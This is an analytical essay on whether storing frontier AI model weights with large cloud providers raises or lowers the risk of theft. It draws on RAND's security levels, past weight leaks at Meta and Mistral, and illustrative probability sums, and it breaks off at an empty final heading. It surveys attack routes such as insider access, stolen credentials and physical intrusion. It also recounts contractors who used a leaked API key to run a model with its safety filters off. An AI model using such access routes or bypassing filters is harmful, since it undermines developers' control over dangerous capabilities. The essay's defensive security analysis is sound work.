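# Does hosting frontier AI model weights on large clouds raise or lower the risk of theft?

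## What it means to host frontier model weights in a cloud

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. The companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Most of them run their models at least partly in data centres that belong to a hyperscaler, one of the very large cloud providers: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The provider, called the host, then operates the machines that hold copies of the model's weights, the developer's most valuable file.

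People who study AI security disagree about whether hosting model weights on a large cloud makes their theft more or less likely. Some argue that Amazon, Microsoft and Google defend their machines better than a young AI company could. Others point to the extra copies, the larger number of people who might gain access to them, and past break-ins at the providers.

### The weights, and why they can't stay locked

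Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a common benchmark in this field, argues for guarding them ahead of anything else a developer owns because producing them takes vast computing power, data and know-how. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Using the weights takes far less. Someone who has the file needs computers to run it, which RAND estimated costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They also need the model's architecture, the plan for how the numbers fit together, which an attacker might infer from the file.

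Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, and RAND expected them to grow. Their size helps defenders, since a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than the theft of a password. But this protection is limited, because a terabyte can cross a one-gigabit-per-second line in a little over two hours, and data centres have much faster lines.

A developer can encrypt the weights in storage and in transit between sites, but protecting them while the model runs is harder. Inference, the work of answering a user's request, consists largely of repeatedly multiplying numbers that represent the user's text by the weights. Ordinary chips can't do that arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and the mathematical schemes that allow it are far too slow for models of this size, so the machine has to decrypt the weights somewhere. Confidential computing reduces the area where the decrypted weights are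 exposed. The hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and proves which software is running, so the host's staff cannot read the data in normal operation. In the press release for the study, RAND (2024) listed confidential computing among the measures that developers should adopt first, and added that none of those measures was yet in wide use.

Hosting a model for inference is therefore a heavier responsibility than storing a backup. An encrypted archive is useless to a thief without the key, which can be kept elsewhere, but a host that answers requests needs both the weights and the means to decrypt them at the same site. Still, most uses of a model don't require free access to the full weights, as RAND pointed out, so a developer can put copy-resistant interfaces in front of them without stopping anyone's work.

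A developer can't take back model weights once a thief has copied them. The copy works as well as the original and runs on machines the developer can't see, where software patches and account bans don't reach it. RAND counted at least one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

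### Theft, account misuse and imitation

Stealing weights means getting a usable copy of the file. Many incidents that sound similar involve no such copy. For example, nobody took any weights in the incident The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling firms who had exploited a flaw to get an API key, the credential software uses to call a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic closed the hole the day it learned of it and contained the incident within 90 minutes.

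If the contractors had taken the weights file, Anthropic would have had no key to cancel. The stolen copy would also have lacked the filters, because filters of this kind are separate programs that run around the model. According to *Anthropics August 2026 risk report reading it for the cybers* (2026), a blog commentary, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 ships with broader blocking filters, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 too.

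In distillation, an outsider sends a model many questions and trains a second model on the answers to imitate the first. RAND's study includes it among the routes of attack, but the imitator never accesses the weights and may end up with a much weaker model. Where the weights are stored makes little difference, since the imitator uses the model the way a paying customer does. Screening customers and monitoring their traffic can stop distillation, but guarding the data centre better can't.

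### Who hosts whose models at the end of 2026

Anthropic sells its Claude models through all three hyperscalers, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to its stock-market filing, which Hindustan Times covered in *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic also trains and runs Claude in Amazon's data centres, on Amazon's chips, and uses Google's custom chips. In the filing, it describes the three companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

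A cloud that sells access to a model doesn't always host its weights, and even on one cloud, different companies can run the service. On 23 October 2026, Gerstenhaber (2026) announced in *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* that Google's customers could choose a Claude service managed by Anthropic as well as the existing one managed by Google. Who manages the service could determine whose employees and accounts are worth attacking to a thief.

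The number of places that hold the weights is growing too. Since October Amazon has processed some Claude requests on servers inside India, which helps banks and public institutions there meet rules on where data must stay, as Business Today reported in *Anthropic Claude models get local inference in India via Amazon Bedrock* (Bedrock is Amazon's service for renting access to models). On 30 November Anthropic, in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), offered Mythos 5.2 to vetted public-sector security teams through GovCloud, the part of AWS reserved for American government work. Two days later Amazon and Anthropic put Claude inside customers' own buildings. According to Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, the customer supplies the site, power and network connection, and Amazon installs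 and runs the machines. All inference happens within the customer's perimeter, so a working copy of the weights has to be there. One early customer is Akbank, a Turkish bank. To reassure customers worried about their own information, Amazon promises "zero operator access" to the underlying data.

OpenAI's models are also hosted on more than one cloud. When OpenAI launched its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, it named Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock as outlets alongside its own interface. Amazon and Microsoft thus each sell models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, by contrast, belongs to a hyperscaler, so the developer and host of its Gemini models can be the same company.

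Developers rent mainly because demand has grown beyond what they could build themselves. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and serving more requests takes more machines. Tom's Guide, in *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude*, reported a $35 billion deal with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, for about 350 megawatts in Texas. Less than a week earlier, there was news of a six-year, $45 billion deal with Nscale, another smaller cloud company, for about 460 megawatts in West Virginia. When Anthropic gained capacity from SpaceX earlier in the year, it could immediately double some customers' usage limits.

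Anthropic's cloud contracts are hard to leave. It has committed to pay at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, about $269 billion in total, whether or not it uses the capacity. Many customers also want Claude available in the cloud accounts they already have, or hosted in their own country. Both pressures conflict with RAND's advice to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of tightly controlled systems.

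### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, money and existing tools they can bring to one operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a developer needs against the attacker class of the same rank. Attackers in a higher class can do everything those in a lower class can.

| Level | What it should stop |
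|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs with little money |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who go after easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber forces |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

An insider is someone whose job gives them access to systems that hold or process the weights. Insiders may work for the developer or, if the weights are hosted in a cloud, for the cloud provider.

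To fill in the levels, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 routes by which someone might get at weights, from trickery over the phone to a military takeover. With the experts' help, they scored how feasible each route is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the route it blocks, adjusting the results by judgement. For example, RAND estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, while the best-resourced state would have more than 80 percent. These figures are expert guesses about how hard it is to attack an average technology company with basic security, and they don't measure how often attacks happen.

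The scale matters for hosting because protection against one class of attacker carries over poorly to the next. Eight of the 38 routes are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but open to at least one of the two state classes. A data centre can therefore protect weights very well from criminals and still protect them poorly from a foreign intelligence service. The state classes are also where the stakes are highest and the least is known. The experts largely agreed on what the three weaker classes can do, but much less on what states can do. Many of those with a national security background told RAND that most of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the lack of a publicly known breach is weak evidence that a state hasn't got in.

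RAND wrote the levels as guidelines for AI developers to apply to themselves. Its scheme covers cloud providers as suppliers, because its list of attack routes includes services that the developer uses and vendors with access to the developer's information.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment, according to a Reuters-based account in Daily Sabah. The rating concerns how well the companies could resist an attack. It is not a finding that anyone has stolen a model, according to newmoney's Greek-language summary of the *Financial Times* report.

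Brianna Rosen, who worked on the White House National Security Council and has since examined the two developers' security, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do a lot more and that the government should require it. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers in general at roughly SL3.

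Both companies responded to the *Financial Times*. Anthropic said it had made very large efforts to protect its models and had invested more in recent months. It called defending them against states a national security matter that required industry and governments to work together. OpenAI called the protection of weights one of its highest priorities and said it uses several layers of defence, including its own most advanced AI systems. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. No other account of the story includes this objection, so it deserves some caution.

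The better evidence about Anthropic is its own August 2026 risk report, in which the company conceded that its safeguards were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against states that use previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer had reached the necessary standard. A company has little reason to invent such an admission. The part about insiders even fits a rating slightly under SL3, the level that should stop them, though this depends heavily on how sophisticated an insider Anthropic had in mind. The public evidence about OpenAI comes from the two unnamed people and from outside judgements such as Rosen's.

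The rating covers each company as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the weak points are in the developers' own offices and accounts or in the clouds that run their models.

### The question in exact form

The risk of theft is the probability that somebody obtains a usable copy of the weights, from any place where one exists, over some period such as a year. Even if Amazon guards its copy well, a thief may take another from an engineer's poorly protected account. The probability also depends on the thief, since an arrangement that hinders a criminal gang may give a state one more organisation to infiltrate.

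The risk of hosting weights with a hyperscaler has to be compared with the risk of the alternatives. A developer that left the hyperscalers would have to host its models in its own data centre, with a smaller cloud such as Lambda or Nscale, or at an isolated site with few outside connections. It could also stay and use one hyperscaler instead of three. Each option changes how many copies exist, who is near them and how skilled the defenders are, so a hyperscaler might be safer than one alternative and less safe than another. The question is therefore whether, for a given class of attacker, hosting the weights with a hyperscaler makes theft less likely than a specific alternative would, given that the developer could actually adopt that alternative.

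## How copies and hosting sites add up to theft risk

The simplest argument against cloud hosting is that it makes theft more likely, because it creates many copies of the weights and a thief needs only one usable copy.

Most of this argument is sound, but the claim that every copy is a separate target is weak. If it is wrong, a developer should worry less about the number of copies and more about the number of companies and buildings that hold them.

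### How one file becomes thousands

A thief may not need a whole copy. RAND noted that a model still works decently when engineers cut each weight to four bits, which makes the file several times smaller. Many developers also build models as a mixture of experts, in which different parts of the network handle different inputs, and RAND thought a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. An encrypted copy is useless without its key, so the risk depends on where somebody could get the weights in readable form.

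Running a model puts its weights in more places. A terabyte of weights doesn't fit in the memory of one AI chip, which holds a few hundred gigabytes at most, so the operator splits each complete copy across a group of chips that work together. Each group can serve only a limited number of users at once, so the operator starts more groups when demand grows, and each one loads the full weights from storage. A hypothetical fleet of 80,000 chips, in groups of eight, would hold 10,000 complete copies in memory at the same time.

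Operators also put some groups in a second or third building so that a power cut doesn't stop the service. They put others in distant regions to shorten delays or to satisfy laws on where data must stay, as Amazon did when it began processing Claude requests inside India. Each region normally also stores its own encrypted copy of the weights, because fetching terabytes from another continent whenever a new group starts would be slow.

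Most of this copying would happen without the cloud. A developer that served the same users from its own data centre would need about as many chips, and so about as many copies in memory. Developers also keep copies for training, research and their own use of a model. RAND lists these as settings where weights need protection, alongside public services and installations that another organisation runs. Renting adds another company's staff and systems around the copies, and sometimes a site that the developer would never have opened itself. Selling through several clouds adds more staff, systems and sites, because the model has to run in each cloud even if one has enough capacity for all users.

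### RAND's advice to keep the copies in few places

Starting at SL2, RAND recommends that developers gather all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access. Many other controls depend on this, since a security team can't log access to a copy it doesn't know about. The rules are stricter at SL3, where employees can't make another copy on their own initiative, several people including a senior executive have to approve each new full copy, and no more than 20 people are able to make one.

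Developers can follow this advice because the weights are a distinct digital object. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the techniques behind AI progress, which spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so no company can keep them on one locked server.

Such strictness is needed because very different kinds of attack can each lead to the weights independently. For example, RAND points out that a thief can still take the weights from a less secure copy, however thorough a company's security is otherwise. The dangerous copy is often one that people have forgotten, such as a backup, a file that a researcher meant to delete, or a checkpoint (a saved intermediate state) left over from training. In RAND's examples, which come from outside AI, attackers got into Uber's user data through backups kept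 in a less protected environment that the live service didn't use, and a thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop containing personal records of 17.5 million people.

Those cases are good reasons to fear unmanaged copies, but they are weaker evidence about the copies in a cloud's inference fleet, which the operator creates on purpose and tracks in an inventory. RAND also counts the lines of defence around the weights rather than the number of files. SL3 allows separate copies for training, research and production, and a production system may hold thousands of them. At SL4, RAND accepts several protected setups, each containing a copy, and says that a setup can be a single device or an entire data centre.

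RAND's rules on clouds concern separation. At SL3, RAND asks for a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud, and for machines that no other organisation shares. It also says that no third-party service should have access to the weights. RAND can't have meant to ban renting, since the same level describes how to use a cloud, but the rule is hard to reconcile with services in which the provider manages the model. For SL4, RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't provide enough isolation, though a more tailored service might.

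### Copies under one operator mostly fail together

An administrative domain is all the systems that one operator's accounts, staff and keys govern, so one failure of control can affect all of them. Suppose a host runs 1,000 machines loaded with the same weights, and they share the same software, key service and administrators. An attacker who takes over an account with authority over the fleet can reach any of the machines, and a flaw in the inference software is present on all of them. An attacker who has neither such an account nor such a flaw gains nothing from having 1,000 machines to try instead of one.

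Suppose 1,000 machines hold copies of the weights, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of having its copy stolen. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen in a year is 63%. If all of the risk comes from a single weakness that the machines share, the chance stays at 0.1% no matter how many machines the host adds.

Real fleets lie somewhere between, probably much nearer the shared end. Machines differ in small ways. One may have missed an update, or an engineer may have opened a connection on another to fix a fault and forgotten to close it. A larger fleet has more of these differences, so the number of copies matters a little. Under one of RAND's SL3 measures, the security team frequently compares the software on every machine with a protected reference copy and investigates any mismatch. This helps keep the machines alike, so their number matters less.

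For network attacks, then, the number of administrative domains matters most, and it can differ from the number of companies or sites. When Amazon installs Claude in a customer's building and runs the machines itself, the weights move to a new site but stay largely within Amazon's domain. Google's customers can choose between a Claude service that Google manages and one that Anthropic manages, so a single cloud may contain two domains. The developer's domain can also extend into all the others. If its engineers hold credentials that control the model on every cloud, one stolen set could give a thief access to the model on all three clouds, however well each provider guards its buildings.

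### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Counting copies is a much better way to estimate theft risk when each holder of a copy is a separate security domain. Both known leaks of leading models, at Meta and at Mistral, came after the developer had given the weights to people outside the company.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models for download to researchers it approved case by case. In early March somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, and the files spread through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. CyberScoop did not identify the leaker. A Meta spokesperson said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended how the company had released the model.

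Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley took a harsher view, writing to Mark Zuckerberg in June 2023 that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model through an API or in a restricted environment that Meta ran.

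If Meta had approved 500 people to download the weights, and each had a 1% chance of passing the file on, the chance of a leak would have been more than 99%. Both figures are invented, but they show how quickly small risks add up when every recipient has the whole file and no common control applies to them all. An API would have removed nearly all of these risks, since a researcher who only sends questions to a model never holds the weights.

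In January 2024, a model from the French AI company Mistral leaked through a link on 4chan under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The file was a quantised version, meaning that somebody had rounded the weights to make it smaller. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a leak but doesn't stop anyone from using the file. The model was an old one built on Meta's Llama 2, but it still beat every model except GPT-4 on one benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. The rounding therefore can't have done it much harm.

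Neither leak involved a reported break-in at a cloud provider. Unlike the researchers who received Meta's model, someone who uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock gets answers from the model and never receives the file, so adding users this way doesn't give more people the weights. The host itself is more comparable to Mistral's customer, because both are outside companies whose employees work near the weights. A host should make it far harder for one employee to carry a copy away, but whether it does depends on its controls, which can't be judged from the Mistral leak. We can also learn little from the leaks about theft by criminals or spies, since a foreign intelligence service that stole a model would have no reason to put it on 4chan.

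### Each building counts separately

One set of accounts can control a hundred data centres, whereas breaking into one building gives a burglar no way into the others. Each added site has its own doors, guards and repair technicians, and is in a country with its own government. But a burglar only needs to get into one site if it holds a usable copy of the weights.

RAND gives two examples of such break-ins, neither aimed at AI models. In Chicago, attackers incapacitated a guard at a data centre and stole servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent soldiers into data centres across the country, where they held resisting employees at gunpoint.

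Stealing a server doesn't necessarily give a thief the weights, because the server normally loses the contents of its working memory when unplugged, and a careful operator encrypts the disks. RAND worries more about someone who gets in briefly and leaves behind a device or program that collects keys or data the next time an authorised person uses the system. That kind of operation suits a patient and well-funded attacker. A government can also send police or soldiers to a site on its own territory. Confidential computing should help, but RAND cautioned in 2024 that the versions then available on AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks.

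Installations on customers' premises are the clearest case. Amazon's accounts and monitoring come with the machines, but the building belongs to the customer. If a thief can get past the customer's guards, Amazon's expertise in guarding its own data centres doesn't help much.

### Adding up the paths

An attack path is a route by which an attacker could obtain a usable copy of the weights. Call the chance that the first path succeeds within a year p₁, the chance for the next p₂, and so on. If the paths are independent, so that success or failure on one has no bearing on the others, the chance P that at least one succeeds is

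P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that one path stays closed for the year. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that every path stays closed, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of a theft.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a capable criminal group has a 5% chance per year of stealing the weights through the developer's own offices and accounts. A data centre run by the developer adds another path with a 6% chance, and each cloud adds one with a 2% chance. Each figure covers an entire administrative domain, including all its copies and buildings.

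| Where the weights are | Chance on each path | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's offices and a self-run site | 5%, 6% | 10.7% |
| Developer's offices and one cloud | 5%, 2% | 6.9% |
| Developer's offices and three clouds | 5%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 10.6% |
| Developer's offices, a self-run site and one cloud | 5%, 6%, 2% | 12.5% |

Moving from the self-run site to one cloud cuts the risk by about a third. Using three clouds erases almost all of that reduction, even though each is three times as hard to steal from as the self-run site, and a fourth would bring the total risk to 12.4%. The riskiest arrangement in the table keeps the self-run site and adds a cloud. A cloud lowers the risk when it replaces a weaker site, but adding one to a developer's existing sites raises the risk, however good the cloud's security is.

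Anthropic uses three hyperscalers and also gets capacity from Lambda, Nscale and SpaceX, so it seems to be adding hosts rather than replacing them. Some of those deals may not involve storing finished models, and Anthropic might not have been able to serve its customers with less capacity. But if a developer uses several clouds, saying they are the most secure in the world doesn't settle the risk of theft, which also depends on how many places store the weights.

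Every row includes the risk of theft through the developer itself, which would be 5% even with perfect hosting. With three clouds, halving that risk lowers the total to 8.2%, slightly below the 8.8% from leaving one of the clouds. Better control of engineers' accounts may also be easier than getting out of a contract worth tens of billions of dollars.

The same method shows how extra buildings raise the risk within a single provider. Suppose a cloud has a 1.5% risk of theft through network attacks on its whole domain, and each building with a working copy adds 0.05 percentage points for physical intrusion. With ten buildings the total is about 2%, the figure in the table. With forty it is about 3.5%, even though the provider's digital security is the same.

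### How far to trust the sums

Real paths are not independent. The three clouds may use the same chips or open-source software, and the developer may manage all of them with the same accounts. A fault in any of these could open several paths together. If half of each cloud's 2% risk came from one weakness common to all three, the total risk with three clouds would be 8.7% instead of 10.6%. Whatever the overlap, the total can't be lower than the largest single risk or higher than the sum of all of them, so it must be between 5% and 11% for three clouds and between 5% and 7% for one. The table assumes independence, which puts its figures near the top of these ranges, so it probably overstates how much risk a second or third cloud adds.

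Thieves also choose where to attack, whereas fixed percentages imply that somebody tries every path equally hard each year. A gang with little time would pick what looked like the weakest point, and if that were the developer's own offices, adding a second cloud would not change the risk from that gang. A gang that spread its effort across many sites would be less likely to succeed at each. But many groups may be trying at once, and RAND noted that its feasibility scores describe a single operation and that the odds of a successful theft rise with the number of attempts.

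The answer changes again with a stronger attacker. Suppose a top state has a 40% chance of getting in through the developer, 50% at a self-run site and 30% at each cloud. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented. The total risk of theft is still lower with one cloud than with the self-run site, at 58% against 70%. With three clouds it rises to 79%, which is worse than the self-run site, whereas against criminals the two arrangements were equal. The number of clouds matters more here because each cloud's advantage over the self-run site is proportionally smaller.

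Nobody has measured any of these inputs, and RAND's feasibility scores can't be used in their place. The sums are useful mainly for ranking arrangements, and even the ranking depends on the guessed inputs. In this example, the whole case for the cloud is the drop from 10.7% to 6.9%, which comes from assuming a risk of 2% at a hyperscaler and 6% at a developer's own data centre.

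## The case that large cloud providers protect weights better than AI startups

The argument that weights are harder to steal from a hyperscaler than from a developer's own data centre rests on three premises: that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have far more security staff, data and equipment than any AI company, that these resources protect the routes a thief could take to the weights, and that a young company couldn't build the same protection soon enough to matter.

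CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, told Computer Weekly, "We handle the threats so customers don't have to." Large cloud providers clearly have the capacity to do this, but it protects against only some of the ways weights could be stolen. The biggest AI developers can also now afford much more security than they could three years ago.

### What the providers have

Microsoft (2026) reports in its *Digital Defense Report* that it has the equivalent of 35,000 full-time security engineers and processes more than 165 trillion security signals every day. A signal is a recorded event, such as a login or a download, that may help reveal an attack.

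The staff figure probably adds up the hours that engineers across Microsoft spend on security, including those who fix faults in Windows or Office, rather than counting the members of one department. A year earlier, Microsoft's security progress report, *Securing our future* (2025), gave it as the "equivalent of 35,000 engineers" working full time on security. Petri's *Microsoft Reinforces Cybersecurity Commitment in Latest Secure Future Initiative Report* quotes a Microsoft executive using the same measure for an earlier period, 34,000 engineers over 11 months. A startup that counted only its security team would leave out the hours its other engineers spend on security.

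Amazon's best-known asset is MadPot, a network of decoy machines that look like poorly guarded servers and record whoever attacks them. Moses put the traffic at about 750 million hits a day. Amazon uses what it learns from the decoys in Sonaris, a system that blocks suspicious traffic across its network. AWS says that Sonaris looks for anomalies among more than 200 billion events a minute, and claims to block hundreds of millions of attempts a day to exploit publicly listed software flaws. Amazon and Microsoft almost certainly count events differently, so the Sonaris rate, which works out to more than 288 trillion events a day, shouldn't be compared directly with Microsoft's 165 trillion.

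The decoys give Amazon information about attacks that a single company can't easily get for itself. Moses reported on Amazon's security blog that somebody tried to use a flaw called PHP2Shell against one of them on 17 October 2026, four days before the flaw became public. Amazon had a four-day start on everyone who waited for the announcement if it recognised the attempt that day, but the benefit was much smaller if it found the attempt in old records afterwards.

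All three providers also design security hardware. Amazon builds its servers around its own Nitro chips, which help keep customers' virtual machines apart. Google's Titan chip checks a server's start-up software for tampering, and Microsoft makes a chip that guards encryption keys. The best-known figures for security spending are promises the White House announced in August 2021, that Microsoft would spend $20 billion over five years and Google $10 billion.

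The providers produced these numbers themselves, and each has a commercial reason to make them large. The numbers also cover much more than AI hosting. Microsoft's engineers protect Windows, Office, Xbox and millions of business customers too, and the total doesn't show how many of them work on the machines that run AI models.

A large company also has more to defend. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company has closed more than 732,000 internal resources to public access and shut down 1.4 million unused apps. These are real improvements, but each resource and app was a possible way in until then. Login protection that resists phishing (tricking people into giving up their credentials) now covers 99.97% of Microsoft's pairs of users and devices, which leaves out 300 in every million. Microsoft already had a very large security operation when a China-based group broke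 into its hosted email, and it started the programme behind these improvements afterwards, in November 2023.

### RAND asks for a much smaller team

For SL3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, and for SL4 about 100 people or more. Microsoft's figure of 35,000 engineers is about 350 times the SL4 minimum.

In 2023, when Anthropic had roughly 300 employees, VentureBeat described the group under Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, as a small team that covered everything from data to physical security. RAND's two dozen security staff would have been 8% of the company. Anthropic is much larger now, and the 5% rule requires more security staff as a company grows. A developer with 4,000 employees would need 200 at SL3, twice the minimum RAND gives for SL4.

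Experienced security staff are harder to find than large numbers of staff. At SL4, RAND calls for at least ten people with hands-on experience, in both attack and defence, of dealing with hackers as skilled as those states employ, plus a significant number of experts who can find unknown flaws in software used worldwide. The hyperscalers are strong here, and this time there is independent evidence. RAND says developers should hire elite outside testers at SL3, and it gives Google's Project Zero and the Microsoft Security Response Center as examples of where such people have worked.

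But people can change employers, as Clinton did when he came to Anthropic after 11 years at Google. He told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect one file, the model weights. The security chief of a hyperscaler, with millions of customers, can't give one customer's file nearly that much attention. Clinton also complained of a shortage of qualified security engineers, which favours employers that already have plenty.

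### Which routes the provider takes over

Cloud contracts follow a shared responsibility model, in which the provider secures the platform and the customer secures its own accounts, settings and software. The division depends on the type of service. A developer that rents virtual machines has to maintain the operating system and everything that runs on it. If the provider runs the model as a managed service, it usually maintains the operating system and the inference software. Google Cloud customers can choose who manages Claude, so the division of responsibility may differ even for the same model.

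RAND sorts its 38 attack routes into nine categories, listed in Fierce Network (2024). The table gives a rough division of the work in each category.

| Category of attack | What the provider guards | What the developer still guards |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Base software on the servers | Its own code and the libraries it imports |
| Stolen credentials | Its own staff's accounts | Its engineers' accounts |
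| Undermining access controls | The permission system | Who holds which permission |
| Bypassing the main defences | Back doors in the platform | Forgotten copies and wrong settings |
| Physical access | Data centres | Offices and laptops |
| Supply chain | Servers, chips and their built-in software | Software suppliers and the choice of provider |
| Access to data or networks | Links between its machines | Links from its own offices |
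| Human weaknesses, such as bribery | Its own staff | The developer's staff |
| Attacks specific to AI | Little | Nearly everything |

Cloud providers contribute most through physical protection. A developer that keeps its weights in a standard cloud provider's data centre automatically meets RAND's SL2 requirement for guards and restricted entry. SL3 adds two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path from public space to the machines, frequent sweeps for intruders, and routine searches for planted devices. A startup with its own data centre would have to organise all this itself, whereas a provider can use the same procedures and trained guards at every site.

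Human weaknesses are different, because the developer's employees are as open to bribery or blackmail as before, and the provider's are now targets too.

RAND stresses that heavy spending on one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, so the share of attacks that come through the developer's side of the table matters a great deal. Microsoft's published figures suggest that this share is large. According to InfoCom's *Η AI επιταχύνει τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις και αυξάνει την πίεση στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026), a Greek summary of the *Digital Defense Report*, 73.3% of attempts to get an initial foothold relied on phishing, other trickery, valid accounts, or users who ran something harmful themselves. Attackers who got in through a valid account went on to steal more credentials in 52.2% of cases. Microsoft's incident responders describe a recurring pattern in which an intruder takes over a person's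 account, finds the keys that programs use to connect to each other, and uses them to gain wider permissions.

Those figures describe ordinary organisations, so they don't give the odds for an AI developer. Frontier developers probably protect their engineers' accounts much better than the average company does. If the developer has limited what each account can do, an attacker who gets into one would also still have much more to do before copying a terabyte of weights. Still, the most common attack routes mostly involve accounts and people, and moving the servers to Amazon doesn't make the developer's accounts and people harder to exploit.

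Large cloud providers also help customers with their share of security. A developer on a large cloud gets ready-made systems, built by dedicated teams, for managing permissions, storing encryption keys and logging every access. This is an advantage, and RAND calls for all of these controls, but the customer still has to set them up correctly. In Microsoft's data, attackers took about 5.3 hours on average to find and break into exposed cloud workloads, according to *L’AI porta il cyberconflitto a velocità macchina*, an article from the Italian news agency Adnkronos. An exposed workload is a program or machine that can be reached from the internet, often because of a customer's mistake.

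A developer also remains responsible for judging its cloud provider's security. RAND's SL3 measures include checking that any supplier whose staff or services could access the weights is as secure as the developer itself. A small company that buys from Amazon would find this hard to check thoroughly. It can read audit reports, but it is unlikely to persuade Amazon to allow simulated attacks on its buildings and code.

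### Whether hosted systems suffer fewer break-ins

Staff numbers and signals are inputs, so they don't show that thieves succeed less often against a hyperscaler. There are no theft rates to compare for weights, because neither of the two known leaks came from a host. The nearest substitute is evidence about other kinds of data, such as a comparison of insurance claims from companies that use hosted email with claims from companies that run their own mail servers.

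Such comparisons can mislead if well-run companies are more likely to choose hosting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that well-run companies have a 1% chance of a break-in each year and careless ones 5%, wherever they keep their email. If 80% of the companies with hosted email are well run, but only 20% of those with their own servers are, the insurer will see break-ins at 1.8% of the hosted companies and 4.2% of the others. Hosting would look more than twice as safe even though it prevented no break-ins.

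A panel study is a better design. It follows the same hospitals or firms for several years and compares the change in breaches at those that moved to the cloud with the change at those that didn't. This removes differences between companies that stay constant, such as their line of business, but not the effects of things that happen at the same time as the move, such as the arrival of a new security chief. Some companies move after a terrible year, and their next year would probably have been better anyway. There is also a bias in the other direction, because cloud services tend to keep better logs. A company may start to notice break-ins it used to miss, and the move will seem to have made things worse.

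Even a study without these faults would be weak evidence about weight theft. It would mostly count thefts of personal records by criminals, because companies must report those, and would miss the quiet operations of foreign intelligence services. It also would not test how well a provider protects a customer that intelligence services single out, as they may single out OpenAI.

Microsoft's email software allows a more direct comparison, since some organisations run it on their own servers and others have Microsoft host it. In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed flaws that hackers were already exploiting in the self-run version. The hosted version was unaffected. Two years later, the China-based group broke into the hosted version and read American government email. Two events are too few to establish a rate, but they fit the theory well enough. Hosting protected customers from flaws that others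 had to patch themselves, but it later exposed customers to a failure by Microsoft that they could have done nothing about.

There is little evidence that hosting weights on large clouds leads to fewer thefts. The case for the providers depends mainly on how plausible it is that their security capacity works as they claim. This is most plausible for protecting buildings and hardware and for patching base software.

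### When AI finds the flaws

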